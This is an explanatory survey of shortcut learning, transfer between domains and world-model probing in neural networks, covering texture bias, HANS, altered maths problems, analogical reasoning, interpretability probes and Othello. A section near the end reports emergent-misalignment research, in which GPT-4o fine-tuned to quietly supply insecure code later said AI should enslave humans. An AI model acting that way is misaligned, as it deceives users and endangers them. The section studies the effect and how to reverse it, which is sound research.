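Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this with much the same bookkeeping as Freeborn's test for compression. A rule costs $L$ bits to state and leaves $D$ extra bits to pay for each example it predicts imperfectly, so with $N$ examples the total is $L + ND$. A simple surface rule has a small $L$ and a large $D$. A more complex causal rule has the reverse, and becomes cheaper overall once

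$$N > \frac{L_{\text{causal}} - L_{\text{surface}}}{D_{\text{surface}} - D_{\text{causal}}}.$$

For instance, if the causal rule takes 2,000 more bits to state and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch happens at 20,000 examples. It never happens in the bird example, because the background rule is both simpler and more accurate in the source domain. Developers would have to change the photographs, since collecting more of the same kind would not cause the switch.

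Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, where the digit's shape determined the label and its colour was a shortcut. Across their experiments, the dataset sizes at which they predicted networks would switch features correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks did switch. In some experiments, they added small watermarks that were hard to learn but more predictive than the digit's shape. With enough data, the networks switched from using the shape to using the watermarks, so more data can move a network towards a surface feature as well as away from one.

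The training algorithm also affects how much a model relies on surface features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, with Muon, a newer one that learns different features at more even rates. On images of digits with one misleading pixel, SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon when it was bright.

### Conflicting cues: texture and shape

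The most direct test gives a system two cues that point to different answers. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled the outlines of 40 objects with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. They showed these images to VGG-19, a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters) trained on ImageNet. The network gave a higher probability to the texture's category for 23 images and to the shape's for 17. Those 17 included 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The network also did poorly overall, with a first choice that matched the shape for 5 images, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31.

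Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, ran a larger test with 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used only original images that all four of their networks classified correctly, so that errors couldn't come from failing to recognize the originals. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

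Geirhos and colleagues also showed that texture is enough to do well on the ordinary test. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right category among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The patch network trained on these images reached only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test.

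Transfer between the two versions of ImageNet was much stronger in one direction. By the same five-guess measure, and without fine-tuning, the network trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on repainted images, while the network trained on repainted images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. The surface account predicts this difference, because ordinary photographs still contain the shapes that the second network relied on, but repainted images lack the textures that the first one needed. The second network was still less accurate on ordinary photographs than a network trained on them, which scores 92.9%.

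Later work has made "texture bias" a less certain description. The usual score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where the two counts are the answers that match each cue. Answers that match neither drop out. A network that matched the shape in 30 images out of 1,000 and the texture in 10 would have a shape bias of 75%, despite failing on 96% of the images. The images can mislead as well. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the borrowed "texture" still contains outlines of the object it came from. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised networks' shape scores, although the networks and the shapes were unchanged. The gain was as large as the gain from training on stylised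 images, so a higher score may reflect weaker texture cues and not better knowledge of shape.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided the forced choice by suppressing shape, texture or colour in turn and measuring how much performance fell. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of contour, and that newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance considerably. Baker and colleagues had found signs of this reliance on local shape in 2018. When they disrupted the overall shape of objects but kept the local features, human accuracy fell to 28% while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered only the local contours, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. In both studies, the networks made little use of an object's overall shape.

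Researchers still use the conflict test, and results for recent systems are mixed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still mostly followed texture on a small version of the test, and that language guidance during training shifted them markedly towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which are trained to capture the distribution of images, tend to follow shape, but that results vary greatly between object categories. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median across categories, which limits the effect of any unusual category.

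### Sentences built to break a heuristic

If researchers can guess the heuristic a system uses, they can write inputs on which the system fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) for natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. This heuristic usually gives the right answer. For example, "The nurse and the pilot slept" implies "The pilot slept". But it gives the wrong answer for "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", which use the same words although the first doesn't imply the second.

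Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the heuristics they tested give the wrong answer for half of them. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 84% on the ordinary test after fine-tuning. On HANS it was nearly always right where the heuristics worked, and far below the 50% expected from guessing where they didn't. A score below chance is more informative than a score at chance, because a system that was merely confused would guess. BERT was following a rule that gave the wrong answer. (Copies of BERT with the same accuracy on the ordinary test later proved to differ widely on HANS.)

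The training data explain much of this. They contained few pairs in which the words overlapped but the second sentence didn't follow, so a model could ignore them with little increase in its training error. BERT did much better on HANS when McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to the training data, which shows that its architecture had not prevented it from learning the distinction.

### Altered problems

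Tests of this kind are harder to design for large language models because researchers can't easily list the cues in so much training text. Instead, they often take a problem that a model can solve and change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, or change a rule and check whether the model follows the new one.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of eleven familiar tasks. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where 14 + 17 is 32 because 4 + 7 makes eleven, which is one nine and two left over. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that digits carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was nearly perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Its scores on the altered tasks were usually above chance, so it had learned something more general than memorised answers, but much of its skill depended on the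 usual rules.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made smaller changes, turning 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filling each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Most models did a little worse on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point. Scores also varied between the 50 versions, but a model with a 90% chance of getting each of the 100 questions right would see its score vary by about 3 points through luck alone.

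Mirzadeh and colleagues found a larger effect when they added a remark that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, depending on the model, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, one of OpenAI's early models trained to reason at length before answering.

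Reasoning models still had trouble with a harder successor test. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) edited 279 difficult competition problems in two ways, one that left the original method of solution usable and one that made it fail while keeping the wording similar. On the second kind, the accuracy of the reasoning model o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. Some wrong answers came from applying the original method without checking whether it still worked. The models had learned a real technique, not just an answer, but a surface feature, the problem's wording, triggered its use. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the numbers cover 2023 to early 2025 and don't estimate what current systems can do.

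### Is it surface reliance, or is the new problem harder?

A lower score on altered problems doesn't by itself show reliance on surface features, because the alteration may have made the problems harder. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, and an extra sentence gives a reader more to keep track of. People who understand addition are also slower and less accurate in base 9, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that humans might show a similar gap.

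Wrong answers are often the best evidence of whether a model is relying on a surface rule. Such a model should make particular errors, such as 31 for 14 + 17 in base 9, 185 kiwis, or "elephant" for the cat with elephant skin. If the task were merely difficult, the errors should be scattered over many answers or concentrated in the longest calculations. A model that answers 30 or 33 to 14 + 17 has probably made a mistake in carrying. One that answers 31 has probably used base 10, though it may simply have misread the instruction. To check for misreading, Wu and colleagues added simple questions about the altered rule, such as which number comes next in base 9.

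Researchers can also compare the altered problems with others that are equally hard but leave the suspected cue intact. In the kiwi problem, the control would be a remark of the same length without a number. If accuracy falls only when the remark includes a number, length is not the cause. Another control is to give the system a small amount of training on altered examples. Quick recovery, as with BERT on HANS, shows that the system could learn to solve the altered problems, but it may have done so by picking up a new heuristic that also fits them.

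A high score on altered problems can also overstate a model's understanding. Researchers publish their test sets, so contamination can raise the score. The model may also rely on a surface feature that nobody thought to alter. A high score on HANS rules out only the heuristics that HANS was built to break.

### Surface features as real regularities

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave direct evidence that features people dismiss as superficial can be predictive. They used adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing the new categories at random, so the labels looked like nonsense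 to a person. A new network trained only on these images classified about 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also appear in ordinary photographs of the same categories.

On this view, a network that uses such patterns has made no mistake, because it was trained to predict labels and the patterns predict them. "Shortcut" then describes a mismatch between what the network learned and what people wanted it to learn, so the same feature can be a shortcut in one task and the proper basis for an answer in another. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than networks for everyday photographs do. That may be reasonable, since texture is a large part of what distinguishes a forest from a wheat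 field.

The argument is right about blame, but it doesn't change the prediction about transfer. Water birds do spend their time near water, but whether the photographs show them there depends on the target domain, and higher accuracy in the source domain can't establish that.

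## How does structure shared between domains carry knowledge from one to another?

A relation can still hold in a new domain where a surface cue is gone. For example, falling distance grows with the square of time on both the Moon and Earth, though the two places look nothing alike. To benefit from this, a learner must first identify the relation and then connect the new case to it. Psychologists studied both steps in people long before anyone could study them in language models.

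### How novices and experts sort physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The participants had no pencil and paper, so that they could not solve the problems while sorting.

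The undergraduates and the doctoral students both made between eight and nine piles on average, and both sorted consistently when asked to do it again. The undergraduates grouped problems that mentioned the same objects, and gave explanations such as "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students grouped problems that looked unrelated but called for the same law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. They also took longer, spending 45 seconds per problem compared with the undergraduates' 30.

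In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which objects and laws varied roughly independently. Two of the problems differed only in the final question, which changed the law needed to answer it. A novice sorted entirely by appearances. He made a pile called "Conservation of Energy" for two problems that mentioned energy but whose main principle was conservation of momentum. A physics professor's piles matched the intended laws for all but one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by law but also split the piles by object, separating force problems with springs from those without.

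Sorting shows how someone represents a problem without requiring transfer, so it provides the separate evidence of depth that a claim about transfer needs to avoid being circular. But the samples were tiny, and the second study relied on a few individuals. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the task with three whole classes, partly with the original problems. Their results contrasted with those from 1981 and suggested that beginners vary much more in expertise than a simple split between novices and experts implies.

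### The fortress and the tumour

Recognising a shared law among physics problems is easier than recognising a shared solution to problems in two unrelated subjects. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied the harder case with a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions at once, so that they combine only at the tumour.

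Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. He divides his army and sends each group down a different road so that they arrive together. In an experiment with 143 undergraduates, 76% of those who read this story and were told it might help proposed the converging rays, compared with 8% of those who read no story. A third group read about a general who divides his army in the same way, but to solve the different problem of staging a parade that would impress a dictator. Of this group, 49% found the solution.

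The hint made a large difference. In another experiment, participants memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, as if for a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 solved it (92%). Of the 15 who were not told, 3 solved it (20%), and two of those gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 statements, so poor memory can't explain the gap. Most of the uninformed participants knew the story and could have used it, but didn't think to.

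Those groups were small, and the percentages vary. When the fortress story was the only one to memorise, 41% solved the problem without a hint. The effect of the hint is solid, and Bauernschmidt replicated it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain why later experiments test people both before and after the hint. To succeed before it, people must notice the analogy and apply it, but afterwards they only need to apply it.

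Comparing examples seems to help people notice shared structure by stripping away what belongs to only one of them. Gick and Holyoak (1983) gave some participants two stories with the same solution and asked how they were alike. Two stories produced more transfer than one, both before and after the hint, and people who described the common principle well were more likely to transfer it. According to Gentner's (2025) summary of the wider literature in *Analogy*, people often fail to retrieve a relevant case that they demonstrably remember, and the cases they do retrieve tend to share surface features with the problem at hand, although researchers have disputed these generalisations.

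Shared structure can also mislead, because a relation can transfer intact to a domain where it doesn't work. When Gick and Holyoak let participants invent their own solutions for the general, 24 of them suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 later suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That treatment fails because the rays would still affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumour.

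### Mapping relations and leaving objects behind

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposed rules for what knowledge a good analogy carries from one domain to another. A person pairs each object in the source with one in the target, drops the objects' own attributes, and keeps the relations between them. Relations in a connected system, especially a causal one, take priority over isolated relations. The rules depend only on the form of the knowledge, not its subject matter, so they can apply to any two domains.

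Her best-known example compares the solar system with an atom. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. The sun's yellow color is an attribute, so it is dropped. The planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it and is more massive. These three relations form a system, so they carry over together. The sun is also hotter than the planet, but nothing in the system depends on that relation, so it is not carried over. The mapping produces hypotheses that may be false. For example, electrons do not follow orbits like those of planets.

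The fortress story maps onto the tumour problem as follows, in a shortened form of the correspondences that Gick and Holyoak list.

| Fortress | Tumour |
|---|---|
| The fortress is in the centre of the country. | The tumour is inside the body. |
| Capturing it takes the whole army. | Destroying it takes high-intensity rays. |
| The whole army cannot go down one road. | High-intensity rays cannot go along one path. |
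| One small group would not be enough. | One low-intensity ray would not be enough. |
| Small groups converge on it from many roads at once. | *Low-intensity rays converge on it from many directions at once.* |

The problem supplies the first four statements on the right, some by implication. The solver has to produce the last one by taking the last statement on the left and replacing the fortress with the tumour and the groups of soldiers with weak rays.

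The correspondence isn't perfect. A large army would set off mines and be destroyed, whereas strong rays would themselves destroy the tissue. The mismatch disappears if we describe both situations more abstractly, as a full-strength attack that can't use a single route. The quality of an analogy therefore depends on the level of description. Gick and Holyoak acknowledge that they worded their summaries to make the relations as similar as possible.

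Gentner's theory has a gap as an account of learning. Gentner's rules specify how to match two descriptions once both are in terms that make the relations visible, but not how a learner arrives at those descriptions. A novice who has encoded a problem as "a block on a plane" can't match it with a problem about a spring, even if conservation of energy solves both.

### Two families with one tree

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gave a small example of a neural network carrying knowledge between domains that share structure. The domains were two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. Christopher and Penelope, the parents of Arthur and Victoria in the English tree, correspond to Roberto and Maria, the parents of Emilio and Lucia in the Italian one. The network took a person and a relationship as input, such as "Victoria"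 and "father", and had to output the person who completed the fact, in this case "Christopher".

Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input made Victoria resemble Lucia more than anyone else. The signal then passed through a layer of only six units. This layer was too small to handle 24 people separately, so the network had to represent each person by a few properties that helped predict their relatives.

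After training, one of the six units mostly distinguished English from Italian people. Others ignored nationality, including one that encoded a person's generation and another that encoded their branch of the family. Victoria and Lucia therefore had nearly the same representation apart from nationality, and the later layers could use the same weights to find the father of either. Hinton had left 4 of the 104 facts out of training. In his later accounts, such a network gets about three in four of the left-out facts right, while a random guess among the 24 people would be right about 4% of the time.

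According to Hinton's lecture *Learning to predict the next word*, the hope behind the second tree was that the network would "take advantage of that analogy" in learning both sets of facts. But the network learned both sets at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show that a network trained first on the English family would find the Italian one easier. Without any Italian facts in its training, the weights from the Italian units would have stayed at their random starting values, and the network could not have given sensible answers about Lucia.

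In *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022) trained small networks to name the shape, size and colour of figures made of one to four squares on an 8-by-8 pixel grid. During training, the figures appeared in only one half of the grid. The networks became perfect in that half but stayed at chance on all three properties in the other, because the weights from those pixels had never received a useful signal.

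Huang and colleagues then trained the networks on the whole grid. Some recognised every shape in the new half within 100,000 trials, whereas networks without the earlier training needed at least 600,000. The advantage was smaller for size (40,000 against 60,000), and there was none for colour. Huang and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned an abstract representation of each shape and lacked only a way to connect new inputs to it. This is like remembering the fortress story without being told that it is relevant, though a person needs one sentence to make the connection and these networks needed tens of thousands of examples.

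The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because earlier training can also speed learning by leaving the weights at a convenient scale, as the experiments with scrambled images suggested. A network first trained on the same figures with shuffled shape names would be a better baseline than an untrained one. A second experiment gives the conclusion some independent support. Networks that had never seen one of the nine shapes named it with 0% accuracy, but they identified its colour and size perfectly without further training. The connections between the inputs, the representation and the answers were already in place for those two properties.

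### Three ways to look for shared structure inside a model

Hinton could inspect six units by eye. Language models are far too large for that, so researchers use indirect tests.

One method takes a probe trained in a source domain and applies it, unchanged, in a target domain. If the probe still works, the model probably encodes the probed quantity in a similar way in both. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo did this with Python, Java and Go in three language models released between 2021 and 2023. Their probes read a variable's type, such as whole number or text, from the model's activity at the variable's name. Probes trained on one language identified types in the other two with accuracies between 0.72 and 1.00.

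They also looked for the parts of the model responsible for this transfer. An attention head is a component that copies information from one position in a text to another. In every model they found heads that linked a variable's name to its type in all three languages, although the languages declare types differently. Switching these heads off reduced transfer between languages most. In GPT-J, a probe trained on Java still scored 0.95 on Java after the heads were switched off, but its score on Python fell from 1.00 to 0.25. Some information about type evidently remained in a form specific to Java.

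A probe can also transfer between domains because they share a surface feature. Python, Java and Go all write the type of a whole number as "int", so the probes may have relied partly on that shared word. The usual safeguard is to train a second classifier on the text alone. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used one to check probes that detect harmful requests. The probes clearly beat the text classifier on a test set whose harmless questions deliberately contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". On a second set, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their lead was as small as 0.03 for one model. The probes also flagged between 29% and 42% of the requests that only sounded harmful.

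Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested transfer between kinds of reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They used 25 tasks of six types, including arithmetic, logic and the interpretation of language. A model answered each question twice, first by writing out its reasoning step by step and then directly, in a word or a number. They copied the model's internal state at one step of the reasoning into the direct run, just before the answer. They labelled the state "recovering" if the direct run then gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They used a probe to predict the label from the state alone.

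Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024, probes averaged 0.84 on new questions from the task they were trained on, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type, and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a similar model, they averaged 0.67 on other tasks of the same type and 0.62 on tasks of a different type. Across both models, probes beat guessing in 587 of 600 transfers between tasks, but those trained on arithmetic did little better than chance on other tasks.

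So something carries over between tasks, and slightly more carries over between tasks of the same type. The gap of 0.06 is weak evidence that the model has a representation for each type of reasoning. Some tasks of the same type are the same puzzle in different sizes, such as putting three, five or seven objects in order. By the paper's list, 12 of the 92 pairings within a type are like this. If those 12 transferred as well as a probe does within its own task, the other 80 would average only about 0.69.

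A stronger test is to move internal activity from one domain to another. If the activity still works there, it must be in a form that the receiving computation can use. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts that asked for the translation of a single word. They averaged the activity for one word across prompts in several languages and inserted the average into a prompt about a different word. The models then translated the inserted word into the language that the receiving prompt asked for. The models translated better with the average than with activity from a single language, as one would expect if the languages share a representation of the concept and averaging removes what is specific to each language.

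The remaining approach starts from features, which are patterns of activity that each stand for one property. Researchers find them by training a second network to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few components at a time. Beckmann and Queloz review examples from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in photographs. Another study found a feature for eyes that responded to written descriptions, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to lines of code that draw an eye. The bridge feature also influenced what Claude wrote. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge.

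In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how such features work together. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite activated features for largeness, and language-specific features selected the word "big", "grand" or "大". When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with the same features for "synonym" in each language, the model gave a word for small in that language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

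This is close to what Gentner's theory requires, because the model represents the relation "opposite of" separately from the things it relates and the words that express them. The picture is partial, though, because the researchers traced the steps in a simplified copy of the model, and they report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found signs that English has a privileged position, so the shared representation may not be neutral between languages.

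### Similar representations can have different uses

The reasoning study gives a reason not to read too much into probes. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the recovering and failed states from each question to compute a direction in the model's activity, and turned the state of the direct run towards it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised average accuracy from 46% to 85%, above the 69% that the model reached by writing out its reasoning. When they instead used the average of the directions for all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

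The probes had found a pattern common to many questions and even to many tasks, but pushing the model along a task's average direction did nothing for its answers. What helped was specific to each question. A plausible reason is that a recovering state often already contains something close to the answer, and the answers to different questions cancel out in an average, whereas the translations of one word have their meaning in common. (The 85% isn't a score that the model could reach unaided, since Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answers to label the states.)

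Representations can also look different but serve the same purpose. Tsatsos trained probes on four language models and applied them to further-trained versions of those models. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes worked about as well as before. Measuring the similarity between representations therefore can't show on its own whether knowledge will transfer.

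In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly that neural networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as text and images, are converging on one representation of the world. They reasoned that images and sentences both come from the same underlying reality. The more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer representations will work for all of them, and large networks that favour simple solutions should find the same one. If they are right, shared structure would be the normal result of training at scale, and learning from images should help with language.

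Huh and colleagues tested the claim on about a thousand images with captions. For each image, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest agreement was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. That is far above the 0.01 expected by chance, and Huh and colleagues left open whether it reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much still to explain.

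Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that some similarity measures rise with network size, whether or not the networks have learned anything in common. After correcting for this, they found that the evidence for convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, while agreement about which items are neighbours remained. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement also falls substantially when the collection grows from a thousand items to millions, and that what remains is mostly agreement about broad categories. In a small collection, a photograph of a terrier may have only a few other dogs as possible neighbours, so two models can agree by grouping dogs together. In a larger collection, they also have to agree on finer distinctions among dogs.

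Even full convergence between two models' representations would not show that either model transfers knowledge between domains. Transfer happens within one model, and requires that what it learned in one domain contributes to its answers in another. Two networks could both represent dogs as similar to wolves without either using what it learned about wolves to answer a question about dogs.

### When an unwanted trait transfers

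If shared structure can carry useful knowledge between domains, it could carry harmful behavior too. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

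Comparisons with other training sets suggest that the model had picked up what the answers implied about the assistant. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code was identical in both cases, so it alone can't have caused the change. However, the assistant was deceiving its user in the original set and doing what the user wanted in the class set. Surface features also played some part, since hostile answers became more frequent when the questions asked for replies formatted as code.

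Researchers then looked for the shared structure inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on several kinds of bad advice and insecure code. A small group of features became more active across these training sets. In ordinary text, the most influential feature responded mainly to the words of morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original model give harmful answers, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a direction from one fine-tuned version of a different model to suppress most of the bad behaviour in versions trained on other data.

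These interventions are better evidence of shared use than the similarity scores are, because changing one feature changed behaviour in many domains. They suggest that the easiest way for the model to fit the insecure code was to strengthen its existing representation of a certain kind of speaker, and that this representation affects almost all its answers. The representation's broad effect also makes the trait easier to undo. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behaviour.

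## How can we tell whether a system models what generates its data?

The interventions on GPT-4o showed that answers in many domains depended on a representation of a kind of speaker. The generative-model account requires something more specific, a representation of the process behind the data. Researchers often look for such a representation in networks trained on board games, where they know that process completely.

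In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose a network's only input is a list of the squares played so far. The list doesn't record which discs have changed colour, or even that there is a board. If the network nevertheless represents what is on each square, it has recovered part of what produced the list.

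### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define this idea precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They split a network at one of its layers and ask whether the activity there matches a simplified description of the world. Their definition has these parts, shown here for Othello.

| Part | Symbol | In Othello |
|---|---|---|
| World | $W$ | A game in progress |
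| Observation | $\alpha$ | Writing down the moves so far |
| Input | $X$ | The list of moves |
| First part of the network | $f_1$ | The layers up to the cut |
| Internal layer | $Z$ | The activity at the cut |
| Second part of the network | $f_2$ | The remaining layers |
| Output | $Y$ | The predicted next move |
| Simplified picture | $M$ | Black, white or empty for each square |
| Modelling function | $\varphi$ | Looking at the game and noting what is on each square |
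| Probe | $g$ | A simple map from the activity to the picture |

The layer contains a world model if, for every state $w$ of the world,

$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

The left side maps the game directly to the picture. The right side gets there by recording the moves, running the network on them up to the cut, and applying the probe. In a real network, the two sides need to agree only approximately.

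Both $\varphi$ and $g$ have to be simple. The usual limit on probes keeps $g$ from replaying the game itself. Usually $g$ must be linear, so it can only compute weighted sums of the network's activity. Without a limit on $\varphi$, researchers could call whatever the probe produced the picture, and every network would count as modeling something. When the world is too messy to describe mathematically, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest using functions that a person can understand for $\varphi$, though they admit that this is vague.

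The definition requires the network to represent only the current state of the board, not how a move would change it, so it is weaker than the generative-model account. It also doesn't depend on how accurately the network predicts. A program that looked up every game of tic-tac-toe in a table would predict perfectly without containing a model of the board.

### Ruling out trivial world models

A network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions. They call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could read the picture directly from the input. For example, arithmetic on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, can reflect relations such as that between a country and its capital, but plain counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of the same relations. If a network's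 input contains those counts, a probe that finds geography inside the network may show only that the network preserved information that was already in the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore want more evidence before they call the maps of places and dates inside language models learned.

A theorem by Floris Takens provides a less obvious case. If $n$ numbers describe the state of a system, then $2n + 1$ successive measurements of a single quantity usually contain a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, so five successive readings of the angle are typically enough. A network that receives a long run of such readings therefore has a copy of the state in its input, even before training.

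*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) compared probes on the layers of networks with probes on their raw input. The networks predict the next frame of the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Probes were scored by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always gives the average. A linear probe on one network's layers located the paddle almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99), but so did a linear probe on the raw pixels, so by this comparison the network had not learned the paddle's position. For the ball's horizontal position, the pixel probe did worse than always giving the average, while the network's best layer reached 0.85. However, a probe on the component that compresses each picture before the main network processes it already reached 0.83, so whether the main network learned the ball's position depends on whether its input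 is taken to be the pixels or the compressed picture.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment to do its task, so that representation is not emergent. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training.) A world model that is both learned and emergent is *nontrivial*, meaning that neither the data nor the task supplied it ready-made.

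A network may contain a world model without using it. A world model is *causal* if the output depends on it, and *causally complete* if nothing else at the same layer affects the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing that neuron at 0 made the network write negative text, and fixing it at 1 made it write positive text. The neuron controlled the sentiment but didn't by itself determine the next character, so this world model was causal but not causally complete.

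Zhang pushed the Breakout network's activity along the probes' directions and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more. But the experiment measured only the size of the change, not whether it was the expected one, and strong enough pushes in many other directions might also disturb a network. The evidence would be stronger if the ball had appeared where the altered activity placed it.

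### From a list of moves to a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran the test that Zhang's experiment lacked. They trained an eight-layer network, starting from random weights, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each square was represented by one of 60 symbols, with nothing to indicate that C4 is next to C5. The network's top predicted move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

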